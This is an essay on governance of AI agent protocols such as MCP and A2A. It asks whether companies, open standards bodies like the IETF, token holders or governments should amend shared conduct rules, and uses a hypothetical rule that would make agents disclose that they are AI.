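# Who Should Amend the Shared Rules of Conduct for AI Agents

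## What shared rules of conduct for AI agents are, and what would make changing them legitimate

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a task by taking actions such as searching a database, booking a van or handing part of the work to another agent. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out one at a time. Agents from different companies now call each other's tools, negotiate and delegate work, so their makers have had to agree on common conventions. Most of these concern the form of messages, but a few concern how an agent, whoever built it, should treat people and other agents. People will want to change these rules of behaviour as agents take on more work, and nobody has settled who should have the power to do so. There are arguments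 for giving it to the companies that build agents, open internet standards bodies, holders of blockchain tokens, and governments.

Conduct rules for AI agents govern what an agent may or must do, such as asking for consent before using data, identifying itself as a machine and honouring opt-outs. They differ from message formats, which specify how agents write requests, label tasks in progress and report errors. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to arrange a house move, and the assistant requests quotes from the agents of three removal firms. The assistant and the firms' agents need shared message formats to exchange the requests and quotes. Conduct rules cover whether the assistant may give the firms the new address before the tenant agrees, whether an agent that answers the tenant's phone call must say it is a machine, and whether the assistant must comply with a notice on a fourth firm's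 website asking automated visitors to stay away. An amendment is any change to the agreed text of a conduct rule, including adding or deleting a rule.

### Formats and conduct

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most widely used specification for connecting agents to tools and data, contains rules about both formats and conduct. The main changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which accompanied the 28 July revision, concern formats. The maintainers dropped sessions and the header that identified them, and every request now carries its own protocol version. The first key principle in the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) is a rule of conduct requiring that users explicitly consent to, and understand, all access to data. This principle remains in the mid-2026 MCP draft.

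A developer who gets the format of a request wrong can expect an error message and can fix the fault quickly. But the protocol itself cannot enforce the principle of user consent, so a developer who skips the consent screen still gets the data, and the person whose files the agent has read may never learn of it.

MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, defines how a server offers tools, data and prompts to an AI application, so developers don't need a separate adapter for each pair of model and tool. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) puts its reach at more than 170,000 tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), begun by Google, covers delegation between agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that hosts both protocols, A2A's main objects include the Agent Card, a file stating who an agent is, what it can do and how to reach it, and the Task,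 a unit of work with its own identifier. ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), sets up three blockchain registries, for agents' identities, their reputations and independent checks of their work. These standards contain few rules of conduct. MCP includes principles on consent. The goals in an early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* are discovering capabilities, negotiating the form of exchanges, managing tasks and exchanging information securely. The later text of *ERC-8004* lets a client score an agent from 0 to 100 but leaves the client to decide what deserves a low score, and it does not guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

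Technical choices about format can also affect conduct. A2A lets agents cooperate without revealing their plans, tools or prompts to each other, which companies like because it protects their methods. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, point out that this opacity also makes it harder to verify what an agent did and to assign liability when it goes wrong. Whoever controls the formats therefore already has some power over conduct, even where no conduct rule exists.

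### Agents deciding among themselves

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, examined how far five protocol specifications provide for collective decisions: MCP, A2A, ERC-8004, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), which covers structured messages and negotiation, and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which covers message routing. They marked each of six dimensions as supported, partial or absent in each protocol. The dimensions were drawn from organizational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate compliance standards. The marks depend only on what the specification defines, not on what developers might build on top of it.

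| Dimension | What a protocol would have to define | Protocols with part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admission, invitation, removal and roles | A2A, ACP, ERC-8004 |
| Deliberation | Structured argument, with turns, challenges and replies | ACP |
| Voting | A way to combine preferences, with a quorum and rounds | None |
| Dissent preservation | A record of the minority's position in the decision | None |
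| Human escalation | Conditions for passing a decision to a person in authority | None |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log from which to reconstruct the decision | MCP, ERC-8004 |

No protocol fully supports any dimension. If full support earns two points and partial support earns one, ACP and ERC-8004 score 2 out of 12, MCP and A2A score 1, and ANP scores 0.

Some of the marks are debatable. MCP lets a server ask the user for input in the middle of a job, but Kang and Diponegoro do not count this as human escalation because it does not send a group's decision to someone with authority over it. Xiong and colleagues read A2A more generously and count human escalation among the things its tasks cover. MCP's only point, for audit, was based partly on the sessions that its maintainers removed about a month later. The finding that voting is absent seems correct however one reads the protocols.

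These results concern how agents make decisions under a protocol and are not evidence about who controls it. In the worked example, five agents decide whether a system design meets compliance requirements. A reviewing agent challenges a claim for lack of evidence, the agents cast sealed votes, the record keeps the minority's view, and a vice-president of engineering receives the decision if average confidence falls below 0.6. All this happens inside one enterprise, under a protocol that other people wrote. MCP's maintainers could add all six features and remain as free to change the protocol's text as they were before. An elected assembly could also be in charge of a protocol that has no voting messages.

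### The disclosure amendment

A hypothetical "disclosure amendment" helps show what is at stake in the choice of process. It would require an agent to say, when asked, that it is an AI and whom it acts for.

People who deal with agents they did not choose, such as the tenant on the phone or a shopkeeper haggling by chat, would gain most. Fraud victims would gain less, since a fraudster's agent will lie. Users of other agents would gain too, because their assistants could check for conflicts of interest once told whom the other agent represents. Companies whose agents already identify themselves might quietly welcome a rule that made their rivals do the same.

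The amendment would hurt companies whose agents sell better when customers take them for human. Its second half, which requires agents to disclose for whom they act, would also hurt people with good reasons for anonymity. A buyer assembling plots of land will pay more once the sellers know who is buying. Someone checking whether a landlord turns away certain applicants cannot do it openly, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may not want an agent to name its user to whoever asks. Developers would have to build systems to track whom each agent acts for, because when one agent hires a second and the second hires a third, the last may not know. The wording is also open to dispute, since "for whom" could mean the user, the company that runs the agent, or both.

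The people likely to benefit from a change are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware that agent protocols exist, while some of the companies that would have to implement it already help write the protocols.

### Legitimacy as a right to make rules

Whichever process decides on the disclosure amendment, some of the people just described will lose. If the process is legitimate, the losers have a reason to respect the result anyway. The word "legitimate" also has a purely descriptive use, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces to Max Weber. In that use, an order is legitimate if people have faith in it, whether or not it deserves that faith. The normative sense is the one that matters for deciding who ought to hold the power. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, define legitimacy in this sense as the right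 to rule. They explain that people subject to that right have "content-independent" reasons to comply, meaning reasons that hold whatever those people think of the particular rule. For example, a club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule they think is silly.

Buchanan and Keohane's definition of ruling includes attaching benefits to compliance as well as costs to refusal, so the idea of a right to rule applies even to a specification that nobody has to adopt. Access to 170,000 tools is a considerable benefit of compliance. Bucknall and colleagues accept that implementers can deviate from a protocol as they please. But each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the next, so the people who define it end up with great power over everyone else and no formal authority.

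They also identify where legitimacy does not matter. Once a country has settled on a side of the road to drive on, almost everyone has a selfish reason to keep to it, and the choice of side is unlikely to cause disagreement. Many format rules are similar. A rule about where a request carries its version number will annoy some engineers, but only briefly. The disclosure amendment, by contrast, divides people by interest and moral outlook, so it needs a process that can bind those who would have chosen otherwise.

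### Input, throughput and output

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people to distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy, or government by the people, means that binding decisions should express the real preferences of those they bind, who can then see the rules as their own. Output legitimacy, or government for the people, means that decisions should serve the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve alone, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation, without letting office holders or majorities abuse their power.

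Input and output legitimacy can conflict. If everyone affected must agree, nobody can complain about the result, but seeking agreement may prevent any effective solution. Majority rule gets more done, but Scharpf thinks that on input grounds alone it can oblige the minority only where the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which requires a strong sense of belonging together. The developers, users and bystanders of AI agents are spread over most of the world's countries and have little sense of belonging together.

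Scharpf's main worry in that paper was decisions that affect people who never authorized them. The German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where voters had no say over them. Similarly, a body that amends a conduct rule for agents makes a decision that can affect nearly everyone those agents contact, and almost none of those people have a say in it. Scharpf also noted that self-governing associations with scattered members have limited power. They either depend on voluntary compliance or work "in the shadow of the state", relying on its laws when members refuse. How far state law would support such an association for agents is an open question.

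Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this scheme left out the "black box" of decision-making between input and output. Throughput legitimacy concerns the quality of that process, including whether it is efficient, whether decision-makers are accountable, whether outsiders can see how it works, and whether organized groups of citizens are heard. A process can be strong on throughput but weak on input. For example, a company might publish every draft of the disclosure amendment and reply to every comment, but give the commenters no vote. In the abstract of the journal version, Schmidt (2012) warns that corrupt or biased practices also call input and output legitimacy into question.

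Both writers took the European Union as their case, and it has elected governments and a parliament behind it. Buchanan and Keohane wrote about bodies at a greater distance from voters, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Monetary Fund, and much of their standard transfers more easily to agents. They do not require global democracy, because no global public exists to exercise it. The consent of states is not enough for them either. Many states are tyrannies with no legitimacy to pass on, and even a weak democracy hardly joins the WTO voluntarily when staying out would cost it dearly. They keep the continuing consent of democratic states as a presumptive requirement and add three more, which an institution can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

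- It must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better.
- Its behaviour must match its own declared procedures and goals.

Outsiders can seldom check these things directly, so the institution must also justify its controversial decisions in public and let critics challenge the terms of its accountability, including who is entitled to hold it to account. The World Bank shows why it matters who has that right. Buchanan and Keohane grant that the Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, but that does little for the people its rules affect.

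The requirement of state consent fits agent protocols poorly. No treaty created the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, and no democratic legislature has delegated the writing of rules for agents' conduct to that foundation. The demand for public reasons and contestable accountability does not depend on a treaty, so it can be used to judge a company, a standards body or a token vote.

### Five tests

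These theories yield five tests for any process that might amend a conduct rule. A process can do well on some and badly on others.

1. Who has a say? This is input legitimacy, and it means comparing the people who can vote or object with the people the rule touches. For the disclosure amendment the second group includes anyone an agent might telephone.

2. Can people contest a decision? They need published reasons and a route for objections, and also some means of reversing the decision or replacing those who made it. A comment page that binds nobody passes only in part.

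3. Do the results serve those affected? A disclosure rule that every agent ignores fails this test, however fair its adoption. So does one that agents obey and that leads a violent man to his former partner.

4. Can someone buy control? Money can enter as membership fees, as salaries for people who take part full-time, or as the purchase of votes. It gets a test of its own because of the damage that Schmidt describes: where control is for sale, a wide electorate and an open procedure prove very little.

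5. Can dissenters leave? If leaving is cheap, staying is some evidence of consent. If it means losing the tools and partners that everybody else uses, staying shows much less, and Bucknall and colleagues think direct competition with MCP is probably infeasible at its present scale. For conduct rules, though, easy exit has a price. The first company to leave after the disclosure amendment passed would probably be one that profits from agents passing as human, and the person on the other end of the phone, who never joined anything, has nothing to leave.

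## The case for leaving amendments to the companies that build the agents

If someone proposed the disclosure amendment to MCP or A2A tomorrow, employees of technology companies would decide on it. Few of them explicitly defend company control. Anthropic's chief product officer, Mike Krieger, said in the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF, 2025) that giving MCP to the foundation would keep the protocol "open, neutral, and community-driven". David Nalley of Amazon Web Services (AWS), who chairs the foundation's board, contrasts its work with "the proprietary control of a few companies" in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026). They defend a neutral place where rival builders can agree on rules, and the case for such a place is stronger than these slogans suggest.

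### Why the builders might be the right people

Adoption is voluntary, so a rule that the main builders reject has no effect. More than 150 organizations back A2A, including direct competitors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), such breadth "only holds together under governance that no single participant controls". When the builders do agree, a change can reach users quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic worked together on MCP Apps, an extension that lets a tool show a chart or a form inside a conversation, and it came out seven weeks after the foundation's launch. Nalley reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Visual Studio Code and Block's agent software, goose, support it.

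The disclosure amendment would need the same kind of cooperation. That is a reason to consult the builders, and perhaps to give them a veto, but it doesn't justify letting them write the rules alone. Companies that implement the rules also don't necessarily get a vote on them. Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to apps, and Tencent's WeChat is connecting to such assistants through it, yet neither company was among the eight with a vote on A2A's text in March 2026.

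Builders can also test a rule before everyone has to follow it. Bucknall and colleagues describe the 1980s contest between TCP/IP, the protocols on which the internet now runs, and Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival suite designed by international standards committees. OSI had the backing of the European Community, national telephone administrations and IBM. Its committees aimed to write complete specifications before anyone had built them, and reconciling competing interests made the results so complex that products struggled to work together. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using email sent over TCP/IP to organize their work on OSI. The A2A Protocol documentation follows TCP/IP's approach of testing first by providing for experimental extensions, which are clearly marked as unofficial and supervised by a maintainer.

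This history supports early testing more than it supports leaving amendments to companies. TCP/IP came out of publicly funded research, and any amendment process could require a working version before adopting a rule. Testing also answers only some of the questions a conduct rule raises. A prototype can show whether the last agent in a chain of three can find out whom it is working for, but it can't settle who should be excused from answering that question.

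Another argument is that small groups decide faster and contradict themselves less. When explaining its governance model, the Model Context Protocol project warned that without a formal structure it risked a fragmented ecosystem and inconsistent technical decisions. It chose a hierarchy because the project already worked that way. Its contributor rules deliberately keep the senior group small and have it delegate work rather than grow. Speed matters most when a format is broken and thousands of tools have stopped working. It matters less for questions such as who may stay anonymous, which can usually wait a few months while more people join the discussion.

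The best argument for company control, at least over conduct, comes from security. Engineers had the technology to encrypt web traffic by the late 1990s, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not encrypt by default. Bucknall and colleagues credit the eventual change to free and simple certificates, a US government requirement for federal websites, and browsers that began to warn users about unencrypted pages. A few browser makers could add that warning without first persuading millions of site owners. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may likewise be useful, or even necessary, for making MCP secure. The companies behind the official software kits for agents could do something similar with disclosure. If the kits made every agent answer the disclosure question truthfully unless a developer removed the feature, the rule would cover even agents whose developers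 have never read a specification.

### Who holds the seats

The AAIF is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Its founding announcement in December 2025 listed 49 members, and it had more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

Members' powers depend on how much they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation currently charges existing Linux Foundation members $350,000 for platinum membership, $200,000 for gold, and between $5,000 and $75,000 for silver, depending on their number of employees. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates but cannot vote.

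Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews proposals for new projects, and one to the technical committee, which oversees technical vision and good practice. The gold members together elect a single board member, and nobody below platinum sits on the technical committee.

The foundation's charter allows at most eight platinum members. AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held those places since the launch, and the price list marks the tier as unavailable. The cap gives some protection against capture because a rich newcomer can't buy a platinum seat, but it also leaves the original eight with eight of the nine board votes, however many members join at lower tiers.

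Bucknall and colleagues find that for the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, the platinum members that donated projects, can each also veto a change to the charter, a new rule or policy, a higher cap on platinum membership or the admission of another project. If the three years run from the launch, that veto will lapse in December 2028.

Nalley defends the arrangement on the grounds that it is open. The technical committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch the meetings or the recordings. Seven working groups, on subjects such as security and agents' identity, admit members of every tier and send proposals to the board and the committee. Gold members have gained some influence through these groups. By May 2026 all seven chairs came from gold-level companies such as IBM and Cisco, going by the names in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups*. But the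 board and the technical committee do not write MCP or A2A, which each have their own decision-makers.

### How MCP and A2A change their text

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who hold the post for life, and six core maintainers, who steer the specification. Under the project's governance rules as of early December 2026, the leads can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. The project uses the open-source term for this position, "benevolent dictator for life".

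The leadership has changed, though only from within. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-invented MCP, has stepped back as a lead. In April 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced that Delimarsky had become the second lead and AWS's Clare Liguori a core maintainer, partly to cope with a growing number of proposals. The project also adopted succession rules. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for them, the earlier governance document named the leads but did not cover what would happen if they left.

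Maintainers serve as individuals, with no term limits, and no company has a reserved seat. The stated aims are to put the protocol ahead of corporate interests and to prevent capture by any single organization. Yet Bucknall and colleagues found that all eight lead and core maintainers work for platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation. One of the two leads also chairs the foundation's technical committee, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. The foundation's roster lists those two officers under Anthropic and Microsoft.

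Only a lead maintainer may propose a change to this structure. The change then needs a comment period of at least five days, the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers in a recorded vote, and the agreement of the Linux Foundation company that formally holds the project. The two leads are therefore the only people who can start the process of sharing power, though they can't complete it alone. Bucknall and colleagues go further and conclude that only these two can decide to share power. The two-thirds vote is a weak check on them, because they appoint the core maintainers and can dismiss them.

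A2A openly gives its votes to companies. Google donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation in June 2025 so that agents could work together without being tied to one provider's products (Google Open Source Blog, *A year of open collaboration*, 2026). Wang and Zhang reconstructed how the project makes decisions in *Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), using files they consulted in March 2026. Maintainers merge routine changes without a vote if nobody contests them. Contested changes go to GitVote, a ballot held on the site where the project keeps its code. Only the eight members of the technical steering committee cast binding votes, and Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, SAP, IBM and ServiceNow each had one member. The threshold is 51%, so five companies must agree.

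A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* sets the quorum for a meeting at half the members and requires a majority of those present to decide, so three companies can decide a vote when only four attend. Meetings are meant to be open to the public.

A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) presents the protocol's move to the AAIF as protection from "single-vendor constraints". That description is fair, since no company on the eight-vendor committee can pass or block a contested change by itself. But the committee does not represent the people its members' agents deal with any better than a single vendor would.

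### How other foundations share power

Bucknall and colleagues compared the AAIF with two other Linux Foundation funds. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) hosts Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation looks after a popular machine-learning library. All three sell platinum membership that comes with a board seat, but they differ in what everyone else gets.

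| Foundation | Governing board, besides one seat per platinum member | Main technical body |
|---|---|---|
| AAIF | One seat for all gold members | One seat per platinum member |
| CNCF | Up to three seats each for gold and silver members; two elected developers; the chairs of two technical bodies | The board elects six members, companies that use the software two, project maintainers one and sitting members two |
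| PyTorch Foundation | One seat per three gold members; up to three for silver members; one for associates; one for the technical council | One seat per platinum member, one per three gold members and one per project |

Neither of the other funds has a platinum cap or a founders' veto. The CNCF's charter also makes neutrality a core value and rejects "pay-to-play" decisions. It creates an advisory body for organizations that use the CNCF's software but do not sell it. The AAIF's charter has no section on values, and Bucknall and colleagues found no conflict-of-interest policy.

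The individual projects differ most over who can remove a leader. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms, so they can vote members out. PyTorch and MCP both have leaders for life, but a supermajority of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove its leader. At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most core internet protocols, a randomly chosen panel of contributors can recall senior leaders. MCP's community has no way to remove a lead maintainer.

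A defender of the AAIF could object that this compares a one-year-old foundation with more established ones, and doesn't cover how the CNCF allocated seats in its first year. The AAIF's age might excuse the thin representation of smaller members, but it doesn't explain the missing power of removal, because PyTorch has both a single leader and a way to remove one. The comparison also has a limit that works against both sides, because even the CNCF's extra seats go to companies and developers, and the people affected by the software don't vote there either.

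### A security change that MCP declined

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security reported a weakness in how MCP's official software kits start programs on a user's machine. Someone able to tamper with an application's settings could exploit this weakness to run other code. One proposed fix was to change the protocol so that applications started only verified programs. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected".

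Anthropic's reason was that MCP treats an application's settings as trusted, so whoever builds the application is responsible for protecting them. MCP's maintainers later clarified this in their security policy. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the remedy would also have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish new files describing their programs, and application makers would have had to enforce them.

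The opposing argument is that developers who build on the official kits inherit the weakness by default. Thousands of them must now add their own protection, and some will not know they need to. A change at the source would have spared them this work, and it becomes harder to make as more people adopt the protocol.

Anthropic's position is defensible, since an attacker who controls an application's settings has already got past one line of defence. But the episode weakens the argument that a small group will impose security from above. The people best placed to impose this fix did not think that was their job, and the burden of compatibility, which slowed encryption on the web, also counted against the fix. MCP's leaders have acted on security before. In November 2025 they moved to a new way of registering applications because developers often got the old one wrong. Zhou and colleagues, cited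 by Bucknall and colleagues, found flaws related to the old method in 96.6% of the servers they tested. The maintainers still kept the old method as a fallback for existing users.

It is also notable who gave the answer in April. Anthropic had donated MCP to a neutral foundation four months earlier.

### The disclosure amendment in MCP's process

Suppose a tenants' association wants MCP to adopt the disclosure amendment. Anyone can propose a change through the process introduced in July 2025 (Model Context Protocol blog, 2025). The association would write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) with the new text and the reasons for it, and post it publicly.

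The association would soon face a problem of scope. An agent might place a phone call through an MCP tool, but the conversation takes place outside the protocol, so a maintainer could reasonably reply that the rule belongs somewhere else. The association could cite the existing principle of user consent as proof that MCP already deals with conduct, but that principle protects the person who uses the agent, not the tenant on the other end of the line.

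The proposal would also need a sponsor among the maintainers. To find one, the association might raise the matter in one of MCP's interest groups, which hold open discussions about problems the protocol should address. If the association qualified as an approved non-profit, it could join the AAIF for free and take part in the working group on identity and trust. That group covers how permissions pass from one agent to another, which is closely related to the second half of the amendment, on whom an agent acts for.

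Once the proposal had a sponsor, it would go to the core maintainers, who meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. If they approved it and neither lead vetoed it, the amendment could enter the specification at its next revision. The process might take a few months, and companies would find it awkward to ignore a rule their own employees had voted for.

If the maintainers refused, the association would probably learn why, because under the project's rules, lead maintainers should explain their reasoning in public. But the governance page describes no way to appeal, and the association could not vote the maintainers out. The same process could also be used to remove a conduct rule. The core maintainers could delete the principle of user consent by an ordinary vote if the leads did not object, and the users it protects would have no vote either.

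### Whether the concentration is temporary

The usual reply to such complaints is that a young, fast-growing project needs firm leadership and can share power later. Some evidence supports this. The founders' veto at the AAIF has an end date. Under A2A's rules, a new committee is due to take over 18 months after the project began, which is late December 2026 if the period runs from Google's donation. Under MCP's rules, the core maintainers should now consider whether their group reflects the range of organizations that use the protocol when they assess a candidate for it.

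These commitments are weaker than they look. When the AAIF's veto expires, the platinum cap and the distribution of seats will remain unless the board changes them, and the eight platinum members hold eight of the board's nine votes. A2A's committee decides the form of its successor and may choose a different date. MCP's leads have no fixed term. Bucknall and colleagues found no time limit on any of these structures apart from the AAIF's three-year period. They also note that MCP's rules became more formal after the donation in a way that let only the leads propose reforms. They do not accuse anyone of abusing this power, but they worry that leaders could favour their employers' products or hold back a feature that helps competitors, and that nobody outside could stop them.

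Delay also favours those already in charge. Each new tool built on MCP makes it harder for dissatisfied developers to leave or to start a fork, a rival version of their own. So the longer a promise to share power goes unkept, the harder it is to enforce. If the charter set a date for elections like those Kubernetes holds, the promise would be much more believable.

Elections like those would answer the developers' complaint, but they would still exclude many of the people affected by the agents, which is the complaint that matters most for conduct rules. Krieger described MCP as becoming "critical infrastructure for AI", and people who depend on infrastructure have an interest in how it is run whether or not they help to build it. Kubernetes gives its votes to active contributors, so a tenant who speaks by phone to a removal firm's agent, and has contributed no code, would have no more say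 under that system than under the present one.

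## The case for open standards bodies

Anyone, even someone who has never written code, can email an argument to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and expect its engineers to address it. The IETF has no members and no company seats. People take part as individuals, mostly on public mailing lists, and don't have to pay.

The case for letting an open standards body amend conduct rules depends mostly on how it handles disagreement. Nobody counts votes, so a company should gain little by sending more staff. People who lose an argument should get a reason, and they can appeal to someone other than the person who ruled against them. Adoption is also voluntary, so a developer who thinks a new rule is foolish can ignore it. But this does little for a tenant who gets a call from someone else's agent and can't choose which rules it follows, so the other arguments matter more.

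### How a draft becomes a standard

The basic rulebook dates from October 1996. It is called RFC 2026, after the Request for Comments series in which the IETF publishes its standards. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, have drafted a replacement that folds in three decades of amendments. In July 2026 it was in the last round of comment within its working group, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*. Under the draft, which keeps the main steps of the original, a change goes through the following process:

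1. Someone posts an Internet-Draft. Anyone may do so, and the draft has no official standing. It expires after six months without a change.
2. A working group adopts it. Each working group has a charter for a particular topic and at least one chair. If the group wants to work on the draft, it takes over control of the text from the author.
3. The chair issues a working group last call, asking whether anyone still objects. If the chair finds rough consensus, the group recommends the draft to its area director, who manages several related groups.
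4. The steering group, made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, announces a last call to the whole IETF. It lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft did not come from a working group. Anyone may comment.
5. The steering group reviews the draft's quality and decides. It can commission an outside technical review or send the draft back, and it can't approve publication without consensus across the IETF.
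6. The IETF publishes the text as an RFC.

Anyone who disagrees with a working group's recommendation can object, even if they took no part in the group. They must first talk to the chair, then to the area director. After that, they can appeal to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee of senior participants. They have two months to appeal after a decision becomes public. The IAB can annul a steering group decision but can't replace it with its own. Someone who thinks the procedures themselves are unfair can go to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organization.

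The process for amending the rules is just as open. Salz and Bradner note that their document can be replaced by the same process as any other statement of IETF practice, whereas only MCP's two lead maintainers can propose a change to how MCP is run. People use this openness. In June 2026, Bernstein (2026) complained on the working group's list that new wording would require open discussion of disputes only "where appropriate", and that the group had no authority to weaken the existing requirement. Another participant, Eliot Lear, disputed this. Whatever the outcome, an outsider can read the whole dispute and join it.

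The process is also slow. The minimum waiting periods add up to about a month, but Salz and Bradner had posted several versions of their text by January 2026, and the working group was still discussing it in July, even though the group's charter calls only for narrow updates.

### Why the chair doesn't count votes

IETF participants often quote the engineer David Clark, who said in 1992 that they reject "kings, presidents and voting" and believe in "rough consensus and running code". Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the organization has no formal members, so it can't determine who would be entitled to vote. Resnick also argues that voting makes for worse engineering, because a majority can ignore a flaw that only a few people have noticed.

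A chair who wants to know where a meeting stands may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. Hums are hard to count, which helps make clear that the hum is not a ballot. If most of the room hums in favour, the chair should ask the others what is wrong with the proposal and start the discussion there, rather than declare the louder hum the winner, which would amount to a vote.

Rough consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with the objections. Resnick imagines a group with more than 100 active participants who broadly support a new protocol. A few people object that it will congest the network and has no way of backing off when it does. Nobody answers them, and 100 people then write in to say the document is ready. The chair still can't declare even rough consensus, because the objection remains open. The group may overrule the objectors if it has considered the problem and can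 explain why the drawbacks of fixing it would be too great. It can't wait for them to give up, and it has to deal with the problem even if the person who raised it never writes again.

In the reverse case, half a dozen experts settle on a well-tested algorithm, but one of them prefers a different algorithm and recruits 100 people to write in support of it. Most are colleagues who have never taken part before. The chair asks whether they have any new information and gets no reply. Resnick thinks the chair may then find rough consensus for the experts' choice, despite the 100 people who wrote in.

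This is a good defence against a company that floods the list with its employees, but it depends heavily on the chair. Resnick concedes that an appeals body would find the second ruling very hard to sort out, and complains that IETF decisions increasingly look like votes. The document describes principles and is not binding.

### A lottery to choose the leaders

Because so much depends on the judgement of a few people, it matters who picks them. Each year a Nominating Committee selects candidates for about half the seats on the steering group and the IAB. In 2026–27 it has seven steering group seats and six IAB seats to fill, according to the IETF's *NomCom 2026–2027*.

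*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process* (RFC 8713, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) sets out the current rules. The committee has ten voting members, chosen by lottery from volunteers, and no more than two may share a main employer. The Internet Society's president appoints the chair, who doesn't vote on candidates. The IAB then has to confirm the candidates for the steering group, and the Internet Society's trustees confirm those for the IAB. The IAB's role is awkward because it also hears appeals against the steering group whose members it confirmed.

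Duke (2023), in *Nominating Committee Eligibility*, replaced the old requirement to attend meetings in person. A volunteer now qualifies in any of three ways:

- attending three of the last five IETF meetings, for which logging in to one session of each is enough
- serving as a working group's chair or secretary in the last three years
- writing or editing at least two of the IETF's own RFCs in the last five years

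Anyone can check the IETF's random draw of volunteers for its nominating committee by repeating the calculation with public data. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) records that on 8 July 2026 the chair named four public lotteries whose coming results would supply the random numbers. The list of volunteers was already public. In the method described in *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004), the chair strings the winning numbers together, and a standard function turns the string into a very large number, a different one for each pick. The remainder from dividing that number by the count of names still in the pool identifies the next volunteer.

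The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that the limit on seats per employer made a difference. Five of the first 13 people drawn from a pool of 168 were from Huawei. Without the limit, Huawei would have had four of the ten seats instead of two.

Duke calculated how hard it would be to pack the committee. Suppose there are L honest volunteers and A attackers, and no limit on employers. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people from n, the chance that attackers take at least six of the ten seats is

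P = [C(A, 6)·C(L, 4) + C(A, 7)·C(L, 3) + … + C(A, 10)·C(L, 0)] / C(L + A, 10)

With 300 honest volunteers, the attackers need 365 of their own to have more than a 50% chance of succeeding. The limit on employers raises that number to 771 and means that at least three organizations have to conspire. A surge like that would be conspicuous, and the confirming bodies could reject the resulting candidates. However, the July pool was much smaller than 300, so the real thresholds are lower. The calculation also assumes that volunteers are honest about their employers.

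The community can also remove a leader mid-term. Kucherawy and colleagues require a petition signed by at least 20 people who qualify to serve on the Nominating Committee, again with no more than two from one employer. The Internet Society's president must then appoint a chair for the recall committee without judging the complaint. A lottery picks the voting members, who investigate and can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority of those voting.

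But the tenant couldn't sign that petition or volunteer for the committee without first spending months on IETF work. btw.media's *The NomCom Lottery and the Insider Pool* points out that a fair draw reproduces whatever bias is already in the pool, and every way into this pool takes time that an employer is often paying for. Some requirement like this is reasonable for choosing people to supervise routing protocols, but it is harder to defend when the same people will rule on what an AI agent may conceal from a stranger.

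### The W3C's paying members

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, has voting members, which are organizations that pay annual fees based largely on their size and location. Each appoints a representative to an advisory committee that reviews working group charters and the final texts of standards. Members also elect most of the W3C's senior technical and advisory leaders. A large company pays more than a small one but has the same single vote, which is fairer than the Agentic AI Foundation's paid tiers.

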